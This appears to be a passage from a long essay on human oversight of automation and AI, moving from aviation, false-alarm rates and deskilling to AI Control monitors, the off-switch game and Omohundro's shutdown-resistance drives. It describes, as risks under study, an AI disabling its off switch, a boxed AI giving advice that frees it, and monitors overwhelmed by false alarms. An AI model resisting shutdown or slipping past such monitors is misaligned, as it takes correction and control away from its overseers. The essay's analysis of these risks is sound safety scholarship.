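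False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions and one of them is harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On average, it will raise 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones. Fewer than one in a hundred alarms will be real, and a person who spends five minutes on each will need more than eight hours to check them all.

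Catching every harmful action would barely improve these odds, because nearly all the alarms come from the 9,999 harmless actions. For half the alarms to be real, the original monitor would have to flag only about one harmless action in 11,000. Engineers could instead send the flagged actions to a second monitor with the same error rates. If the two monitors made their mistakes independently, there would be about five false alarms for every four real ones, and the pair would miss 19 per cent of the harmful actions. But two monitors with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

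People tend to ignore an alarm that is often false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reviews earlier research suggesting that a person with an automatic alarm may outperform a person without one only when false alarms are fairly uncommon. A designer who lowers the alarm's threshold to avoid missing anything also causes more false alarms, which can make the system less safe.

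### Automation surprises

By the 1990s an airliner's computers could also change what they were doing without a new instruction from the pilot. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Billings used the term "automation surprises" for cases in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) drew on surveys, incident reports and simulated flights. Typical questions from pilots were "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

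A surprise usually starts with a small misunderstanding. A pilot enters a wrong setting, or the system switches modes based on its own logic and sensor readings. The crew usually notices from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when three conditions coincide: the system acts without having just been instructed to, the crew doesn't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

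Most surprises did no harm because skilled pilots worked around them. Training managers told the researchers that pilots most needed to learn when to switch the system off, and that there was too little time to teach the rest. Woods and Sarter concluded that automation gave crews new things to learn, although airlines had expected it to save on training. They also concluded that dealing with the automation added the most work in emergencies, when crews were least able to take it on.

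Woods and Sarter saw a failure of coordination between the crew and the automation, which designers could reduce by making it easier to see what the system was doing and would do next. They rejected the designers' common reply that the system had "performed as designed" and the crew had behaved erratically. They also rejected the idea that the aircraft simply had too much automation. Their evidence is good on how surprises arise but, as they acknowledged, weaker on how much surprises add to the accident rate.

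### Billings's principles

Billings wanted a design philosophy that would prevent such accidents. He defined human-centred automation as automation that works cooperatively with people towards stated objectives, and he treated it as a tool or resource, even if it could learn and carry out tasks by itself. His principles start from the pilot's legal responsibility for the flight:

- The pilot must be in command, and to command effectively must be involved in the operation.
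- To be involved, the pilot must have information, including enough to monitor the automation.
- The automation must behave predictably, or the pilot will not recognise a failure.
- The automation must also monitor the pilot, because people fail too.
- Each must know what the other intends, or neither can monitor the other well.

The last two go beyond calling for human control. Billings pointed to the ground proximity warning, which tells pilots that they are about to hit terrain and leaves the manoeuvre to them. Collisions with terrain fell sharply after airlines introduced it in 1975. Automation had created a new class of accident, but he acknowledged that American accident rates had held steady or fallen during ten years of highly automated two-pilot aircraft.

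He kept people in command partly because, unlike computers, they could pick out signals in noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer had foreseen. Like Licklider's division of labour, this reason weakens as machines improve, but the pilot's responsibility is a separate reason that does not depend on who is better at flying.

### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight's last minutes almost second by second. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot. Shortly after two in the morning, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls.

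At 2:10:05 ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

The younger co-pilot said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up, far too sharply for that altitude. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and slowed down. His colleague recognised that they had lost their speed readings, but then read out a series of messages about the consequences. None of the messages gave the cause, although the computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed. Neither pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

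A stall warning sounded at 2:10:51 and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose, and neither man mentioned the warning. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. He had missed what led to this, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything.

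The warning then became misleading. The system rejected its measurements of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which stopped the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. None of the displayed speeds had been wrong for more than about a minute.

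The accident illustrates most of Bainbridge's argument. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, and in their few stall exercises they had flown lower and expected the warning. They had to take over in seconds, and the captain had to do so without having followed what came before. The pilots may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which was true in its normal mode. The accident was also an automation surprise. Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and the autopilot did, but the reason for its failure was not obvious.

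The pilots made serious errors, but BEA found that crews in earlier losses of airspeed in cruise had also tended to treat the stall warning as irrelevant and had not applied the emergency manoeuvre. Because those flights had ended without a serious departure from the flight path, Air France, Airbus and the regulators had assumed that the procedure was controlling the risk. BEA concluded that the safety model relied on the crew to steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, and that a single shock could leave them unable to do either.

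The BEA leaves blame to the courts. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, overturning an earlier acquittal. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), and fined each €225,000. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal and noted that the judgment contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions. If the ruling stands, a company will not be able to count on a human supervisor being held responsible in its place.

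### Whether AI wears away skill

Researchers have tested Bainbridge's prediction directly on doctors who use AI during colonoscopies. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. It looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

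A drop of six percentage points is large for experienced doctors in so short a time. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also cannot separate lost skill from a habit of looking less carefully when the usual markers are missing. The difference matters to a hospital because practice might restore lost skill but not correct the habit.

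Randomised studies have tested the other half of the prediction, about people who never learn to do the job by hand. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld the answers, improved practice scores by 127 per cent and largely removed the harm in the exam.

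Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a smaller trial with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. The group with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the group without one. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference could have been chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs when checking a machine's code. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write everything, but they had chosen to work that way, so they may have been more diligent to begin with.

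Bainbridge had wondered how much an operator would learn from a display so good that it required no thought. The two trials support her suspicion over an hour or a few weeks, but they do not show what happens over a career. The results for students who got hints show that a designer can avoid much of the loss in learning by making people do the part they need to learn.

### What laws and alignment papers took from this

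Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

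Much of this could have come from Billings. The Act explicitly covers misuse but is weaker on the other problems. Article 14 sets no limit on false alarms, and it does not require overseers to practise without the system or anyone to test whether a person can take over in the time available. A hospital could comply with the article even if its trained, well-informed doctors found fewer adenomas each year.

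Green (2022) made a harsher criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which reviewed 41 such policies. He found that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect, so the policies can lend legitimacy to faulty systems. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. They would then address Bainbridge's question at the start of the process, while a designer can still act on the answer.

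Alignment researchers were quicker to address the shortage of human attention than its decline. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treated human evaluation as too expensive to use often and asked how an AI system could learn from a little of it. *AI Control* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) went further by testing safeguards against a model that deliberately tries to cause harm. A weaker, trusted model scores pieces of code for suspiciousness, and people audit only the few with the highest scores. This is a sensible response to the base-rate problem because it keeps the number of audits within what people can do.

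Both papers, though, treat the person mainly as a scarce source of good judgements. Neither measures how an auditor performs after months of finding almost nothing, or whether auditors who work with AI every day keep the skill to audit it. The evidence from cockpits and clinics suggests that steady performance and lasting skill are the assumptions most likely to fail.

### Supervising a system more capable than its supervisor

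An alignment researcher could reply that the cockpit is a poor model for advanced AI. Pilots can fly the aircraft without the autopilot, so practice and better displays can restore their ability to take over, but practice would not help people take over a task they could never do. An autopilot also behaves the same way whether or not the pilot is watching. A capable AI system with aims of its own might behave well only when someone was likely to check, so a human monitor's error rate in testing would be a poor guide to their error rate in use. And if the machine handles emergencies better than any person, handing them to a person makes things worse.

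The reply is right about some of the remedies. Manual practice and last-second takeover make sense only where the person can do the job, and the range of such jobs is shrinking. The reply is much less persuasive about the problems. A person's attention fades after half an hour of watching nothing happen, however capable the system is, and a hundred false alarms are as tiring from an advanced system as from a simple one. Bainbridge's impossible task was already to supervise a machine that decides better than its supervisor, and it gets harder as the machine's advantage grows.

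One of her remedies does not depend on the supervisor's ability. She wrote that engineers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, for failures too fast for any operator to handle. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

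## The 1997 debate over software agents and the design of systems that ask first

Seven years before Bainbridge's paper, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had proposed a different limit on automation. He argued that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, no matter how well computers might make them.

In 1966 Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped for automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement formed by living a human life. He recalled McCarthy asking what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum rejected the question because he thought a computer's intelligence would remain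 alien to human concerns whatever anyone told it. He also worried about large programs that many people had altered over the years, until nobody understood them or took responsibility for what they did.

Weizenbaum's reason for leaving judgment to people, unlike Licklider's, does not weaken as machines improve, but it is hard to apply outside his clearest cases. A hospital that agrees with him about psychotherapy must still decide whether choosing a drug dose takes wisdom or only calculation.

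Terry Winograd, whom Markoff counts among those who changed sides, left AI for other reasons. Between 1968 and 1970 he wrote SHRDLU, a program that took commands in English about a simulated world of coloured blocks, carried them out and explained its actions. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), he said he had come to doubt that human intelligence resembles the programs AI researchers wrote. He set out this criticism in a book with Fernando Flores, a former member of Chile's government. He had also realised that making computers easier to use was not the same as making them use ordinary language. Much of what AI had learned about human thinking could help designers fit computers to people.

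Winograd also helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which campaigned mainly on nuclear war, but he told Vendelø that this had nothing to do with leaving AI. His move is therefore weak evidence about whether worries about safety divided the two fields. It had more to do with his forecast that the missing science would come from biology and not from more computer development. He still expected this in 2000, and today's AI systems have proved him wrong.

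### Shneiderman, Maes and who should act

By the 1990s, researchers were arguing about whether software on an ordinary office computer should act without a command. Ben Shneiderman, who ran the University of Maryland's human-computer interaction laboratory, and Pattie Maes, who led the software agents group at MIT's Media Laboratory, debated this twice in early 1997. The magazine *interactions* printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

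Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces that show people the objects they are working on and let them act by pointing, in small reversible steps with immediate results. He argued that people who can predict what their actions will do feel in control and will take responsibility for the outcome. He showed the audience a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the number of days until a decision on their treatment. Some odd lines looked like a bug, but when his team clicked on the points, they found that police in one county had brought in a group of young people on the same day for possessing narcotics. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

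Maes replied that nobody could draw such a chart of the World Wide Web, which had no structure and changed all the time. She said that computers were getting more complex, their typical users had less training, and people had more to keep track of, so that beyond a certain load they had to delegate. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, let a student tell an agent to ask $12 for a second-hand CD, accept no less than $9, and take up to two months to sell it. The agent then negotiated with other people's agents.

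She accepted that delegation has a drawback, since someone who always calls a mechanic never learns about cars, but she was content to learn about other things instead. That is reasonable for cars, because the owner can tell whether the car runs and can find another mechanic if it doesn't. The studies of doctors and programmers who use AI suggest that it is less reasonable for a person who is supposed to check the work.

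Shneiderman's objection was mostly about responsibility. In his 1997 paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he complained that advocates of agents usually avoided asking who is to blame for a failure, and that their designs rarely let users monitor the agent. He also anticipated the compromise of having the system ask first. He thought this would help, but warned that the questions could still annoy people and break their concentration.

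An audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes said she worked on problems where mistakes, such as suggesting a dull web page, do little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. Shneiderman pointed to Sheridan's work on supervisory control and said that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might help. They seem to have agreed that agents like the ones Maes built did not belong in a cockpit.

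Maes and Shneiderman also moved closer on office software. In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes had written for the March debate that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". On stage she called the two approaches complementary. She said that users must understand what an agent does and be able to bypass it, and that they should take responsibility for agents that act for them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, if the controls stayed predictable. He still thought that calling software an agent encouraged people to blame the computer. He also said that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic. This is only one side's account, but if it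 is right, the split kept a safety question off at least one conference programme.

### Horvitz's calculation

Shneiderman and Maes had agreed that people should stay in control of their agents, but they had not agreed on when an agent should act. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) started from their debate and proposed a way to calculate when an agent should act. Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research had built LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then waited, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

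Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if not. The system weights the first value by *p*, the probability that the user wants the appointment, and the second by 1 − *p*. The sum is the option's expected utility, and the system picks the option with the highest expected utility. Horvitz left the values as symbols, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if unwanted | Expected utility |
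|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.2*p* |
| Wait | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 0.5*p* |

Asking is slightly worse than acting when the user wants the appointment, because the question takes time, but much better when the user does not. If the probability *p* that the user wants it is 0.6, acting is worth 0.6, waiting 0.7 and asking 0.82, so the system should ask. Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.5*p* = 0.7 + 0.2*p*, at *p* ≈ 0.43, and asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.2*p* = *p*, at *p* = 0.875. The system therefore waits when *p* is below 0.43, asks when it is between 0.43 and 0.875, and acts when it is higher.

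The thresholds depend on the stakes. If the action is deleting files and an unwanted deletion is worth −9 instead of 0, the system should keep asking until *p* reaches about 0.99. Now take the original numbers, but with a user who is concentrating hard, so that any question lowers the value of the outcome by an extra 0.2. Asking is then never the best option, and the system goes straight from waiting to acting when *p* passes two-thirds. The larger penalty for asking leads to more unrequested actions, which is probably not what a busy user would want. An unwanted action would usually also be worse for a busy user, and a designer who left this out would get the wrong behaviour.

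Most of Horvitz's twelve principles are about limiting the damage from wrong guesses. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. If the user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. Users could start it at any time by clicking an icon. It also learned how long to wait before offering help, since people wanted more time to read longer messages. Users could set the two thresholds, and setting the threshold for acting at 1 would have made LookOut close to tool AI.

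The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. The version of LookOut that Horvitz described learned at first from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Suppose such a system estimates *p* at 0.9 for a group of messages, but users want an appointment for only 60 per cent of them. It will act every time, even though acting is the worst of the three options when the true *p* is 0.6.

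An earlier experiment showed how such errors could lead to more errors. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), first presented in 1998, describes a study that put spreadsheet users in one room and human experts in another. The experts watched the users' screens and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. Even the experts were usually unsure what the users were trying to do. When the advice was wrong, users often took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed correctly, and gave more bad advice. The experts improved with practice, partly by offering less advice and starting it with "if you are trying to".

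Microsoft released the Office Assistant, which grew out of this research, in January 1997, the month of the first debate. The experiment is small and old, but the difficulty it revealed remains for any assistant that learns from behaviour, because the assistant's advice changes that behaviour.

### The off-switch game

LookOut had no incentive to stop a user from dismissing it. A more capable agent might have one, because it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. In 2016 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included Stuart Russell looked for a design that would remove this incentive.

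Their starting point was the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it with Wiener's sentence about putting the right purpose into a machine. In the game, a person and a robot share the goal of getting the person what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does.

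This gives the person a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that took this choice at face value, and had no earlier idea of the person's tastes, would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that they value the two almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own two items and gains 3.2 from the robot's. Assistance games therefore need people to do some of what Engelbart wanted, which was to change how they work to suit the new tool.

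*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to shutdown. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person can always tell good actions from bad ones, proposing it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore does better by letting the person switch it off, even though its only goal is to benefit the person.

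People make mistakes, as the research on supervisors found. If the person wrongly stops good actions and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*. That beats acting at once only while *e* is below 0.4, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong in this example. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, it gains by deferring only if the person errs less often than it would. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of itself should defer only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

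The result is reassuring when the robot's confidence is justified, but an overconfident robot overrides the person in exactly the cases where a veto would have helped. The paper concludes that such a robot will be hard to correct. It also finds that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

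Their own model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, rather than erring at a fixed rate. It gives the chance that the person allows an action worth *U* as 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With β at 5, the person is wrong 45 per cent of the time about an action worth 1, but only 12 per cent of the time about an action worth 10. People do often take more care when the stakes are higher, but the crew of Air France 447 misread what was happening even though their lives depended on it.

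The robot must also treat the person's choice of whether to press the off switch as evidence about what the person wants. If it treats that choice as random, it gains nothing by deferring, because either acting or switching itself off would do at least as well. The game also gives the robot no other way to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. This seems the most serious gap, since a capable AI system has many ways to learn about people.

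Later researchers kept the central result but changed the assumptions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the original analysis treated the human as an irrational player and calculated the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions. They modelled the human as rational but with random preferences, so they could calculate the robot's best action for any belief it might hold.

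In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the person send information before the robot decides. In their example, someone compares risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates the person's taste from the answers. They found again that the robot must be uncertain about the person's preferences to leave the off switch alone, and that the person has nothing to gain by lying. But error-free comparisons reveal only the order in which the person ranks the recipes, not how much better one is than another. Horvitz's thresholds depend on how much better or worse each outcome is, so a system that learned only from such rankings would lack the information to set them.

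### Whether the later idea came from the earlier one

Horvitz's assistant and the Berkeley robot are both unsure what a person wants, and both consult the person when the benefit of an answer is likely to outweigh the trouble of asking. "The Off-Switch Game" does not cite Horvitz. It traces the problem to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing and to later arguments that agents will try to preserve themselves. It compares its solution to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice for someone who uses it well.

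Both Berkeley papers are indirectly linked to the Lumière project. They discuss *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which cites Lumière, and the off-switch paper uses the same kind of cooperative goal. Fern and colleagues tested an assistant that suggested folders for opening and saving files. If a user ignored its suggestions, the assistant treated this as evidence about which folder the user wanted and guessed again. With this change, and with every folder available as a guess, a simulated user needed an average of 1.23 clicks to reach the right folder, a small improvement on the 1.37 needed with an earlier predictor.

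The Berkeley group most likely reached the idea separately, from the decision theory that both fields use, with a little influence through Fern and colleagues. Its members could still have read Horvitz without citing him. His paper remains standard in HCI, and Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, calls it the foundational framework for proactive systems.

The Berkeley researchers added an explanation of why a machine might resist correction and a condition under which it would not. They left out most of what Horvitz had learned about asking, including how disruptive an interruption is, when best to interrupt and the user's right to set the thresholds. Those omissions make sense in a model meant to isolate one incentive, but anyone building an agent has to account for these factors.

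### Shneiderman's case for high automation and high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman later argued that Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels had misled designers into thinking that more automation must mean less human control. He proposed separate scales for automation and control, and urged designers to aim high on both. He made exceptions for devices such as airbags, which have to act faster than a person can, and for activities such as playing the piano, which people want to do themselves.

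One of his examples was the phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically while the person sees the picture, frames it and decides when to take it. At the second 1997 debate, a colleague of Maes borrowed Shneiderman's autofocus camera to photograph the stage. Almost all the pictures were sharp images of the poster behind the speakers, because the camera focused on whatever was in the middle of the frame and the colleague did not know this. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the colleague who used it, and perhaps the manufacturer, because its design gave too little feedback. Later cameras automated more and also gave people more control, because they showed the result in advance.

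The example supports Shneiderman, but it is an easy case because anyone can judge a photograph at a glance and take another. A person who receives ten thousand lines of code from an AI agent cannot judge them at a glance, and stop buttons and settings do not help much if the person cannot tell when to use them. High automation and high control can coexist where people can judge the result easily. Shneiderman's two scales do not show how to make judging easy, which is most of the difficulty with advanced AI.

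Henry Lieberman, who had built one of the agents that Maes described in 1997, made a different criticism earlier. In *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, Lieberman (2009) questioned Shneiderman's demand for predictability. He wrote that ordinary software already no longer met it, since few people can predict where Microsoft Word will put a picture. For complex programs, he thought a better test was whether they behave reasonably. He also saw a trade-off between predictability and the convenience of software that anticipates what people want, and thought designers could study and manage it.

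People use chatbots even though nobody can predict their exact words, which supports Lieberman's view on usefulness. But predictability has a safety advantage that his test lacks, because users know at once that something is wrong when a predictable system does something unexpected, while a system that is only reasonable can fail in a way that also looks reasonable.

### When an AI agent should ask for clarification

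AI agents that write software or run errands on the web have made Horvitz's question of when to ask the user practical again. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed important details from bug reports, then gave the reports to coding agents that could ask a simulated user for what was missing. The agents did much better when they asked, but the models of early 2025 were poor at telling which reports were incomplete, and so at judging when to ask.

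Other researchers have tried to make assistance games large enough to be useful. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in the game Minecraft without knowing which of an enormous number of possible structures they had in mind. People needed fewer actions with its help. The assistant learned what they wanted largely by watching them build, which gives an assistant less need to interrupt.

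Learning by watching has its own risk, as the block-building example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows. A robot sees a person place a block and has to work out which of two shapes the person is building. It can tell from that move only if the person would have placed the block elsewhere when building the other shape. So the robot needs to know what the person would have done in that case, and if it is wrong, it can become confident of the wrong shape without ever seeing a reason to ask.

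Questions also become more of a burden as the number of agents grows. Benavoli and colleagues show that the best strategy in their game changes once sending a message carries a penalty for the person. Horvitz's calculation handles one question at a time, but a person may now have several agents at work. If ten agents each take 60 steps an hour and ask about one step in twenty, the person gets 30 questions an hour. Answers at that pace are likely to become careless, and in the off-switch game the machine has a reason to stop deferring to a careless judge.

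## The 2012 argument over tool AI and the choice of agents as the thing to make safe

The off-switch game starts with a robot that can act, and the problem is to find a reason it would let people stop it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why people who worried about AI started with such machines. Most software shows people information and leaves the decision to them, and he thought very capable AI could do the same. Writers on the dangers of AI had been discussing machines with goals for about fifty years, but Karnofsky could find no published answer to his question.

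### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to Omohundro's drives

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to extermination, so the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

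His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), states the argument more precisely. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* dates the first draft to April 1963, the year ARPA began funding Engelbart.

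Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often omit this condition, as organism.earth's page of Good quotations does. The condition matters because a machine that tells people how to control it is giving advice. Good's argument requires a machine that designs well, but not one that carries out its own designs.

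Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more certain that such a machine would not stay an adviser. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He thought it would not work to confine the machine and examine its results before using them, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed in 1986. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who could surely think of helpful advice that would also happen to set the prisoner free. Vinge thought strict built-in rules would fail too, because they would make the machine less capable and competitors would build one without them.

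Vinge also described another route to superhuman intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification, Engelbart's phrase. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and building decision aids in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. He thought this route was probably easier than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He had hoped it would also be "clearly safer", but he gave up that claim. He worried that amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and thought a machine built from scratch might turn out more benign because people have evolved to compete in deadly ways. His warning about giving great power to a few people is fair, but it applies equally to a few people who own a powerful machine.

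Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on these problems. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he took the AI field's aim to be a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind" and asked how to make that mind benevolent. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he compared AI with human self-improvement. People learn, practise and build on earlier discoveries, but the brain that makes the discoveries has barely changed in ten thousand years. An AI system might be able to rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking, and so improve much faster.

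Late in 2008 Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to Engelbart in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The debate, later published as a book, was about whether a small project could use its own improvements to get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson cited Engelbart's laboratory as a group that had tried something similar and had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's bootstrapping was not recursive enough, because better tools sped up only part of the work and left the human brain as it was.

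Licklider's diary gives a rough idea of how much this limits the gains. If 85 per cent of thinking time goes on preparation, then perfect tools for preparation would make a researcher almost seven times as fast. Any further gain would require tools that took over some of the thinking. A sevenfold gain would be enormous, but not an explosion. The debate also shows that at least one founder of alignment research knew about Engelbart's strategy and set it aside for a reason to do with speed rather than safety.

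In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a machine with goals could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a harmful goal. He described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless engineers counteracted them. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't win games while switched off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would improve its play, and to resist changes to its goal, because with a different goal it would stop trying to win. The argument assumes only that the robot can predict what will happen to it and choose actions accordingly, not that it feels fear or ambition.

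Omohundro's argument for self-preservation requires a goal that reaches far enough into the future. A program that translates one sentence and then stops gains nothing by surviving. Omohundro defined artificial intelligence as a system with goals "which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so his conclusions apply to agents by definition. Karnofsky objected to this definition.

### Karnofsky's proposal

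People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute as a charity. Karnofsky first tried out his argument in a published conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute (GiveWell, 2011). In May 2012 he set it out at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on the forum LessWrong. He declined to recommend the charity, partly because the institute seemed to assume that any very capable AI would be an agent.

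His main example was Google Maps, which gives possible routes a score and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale it reaches about level 4, where the computer proposes an action and a person decides whether to take it. Karnofsky described the difference from an agent as a difference in the last instruction:

- A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and then summarises the calculation for a person.
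- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

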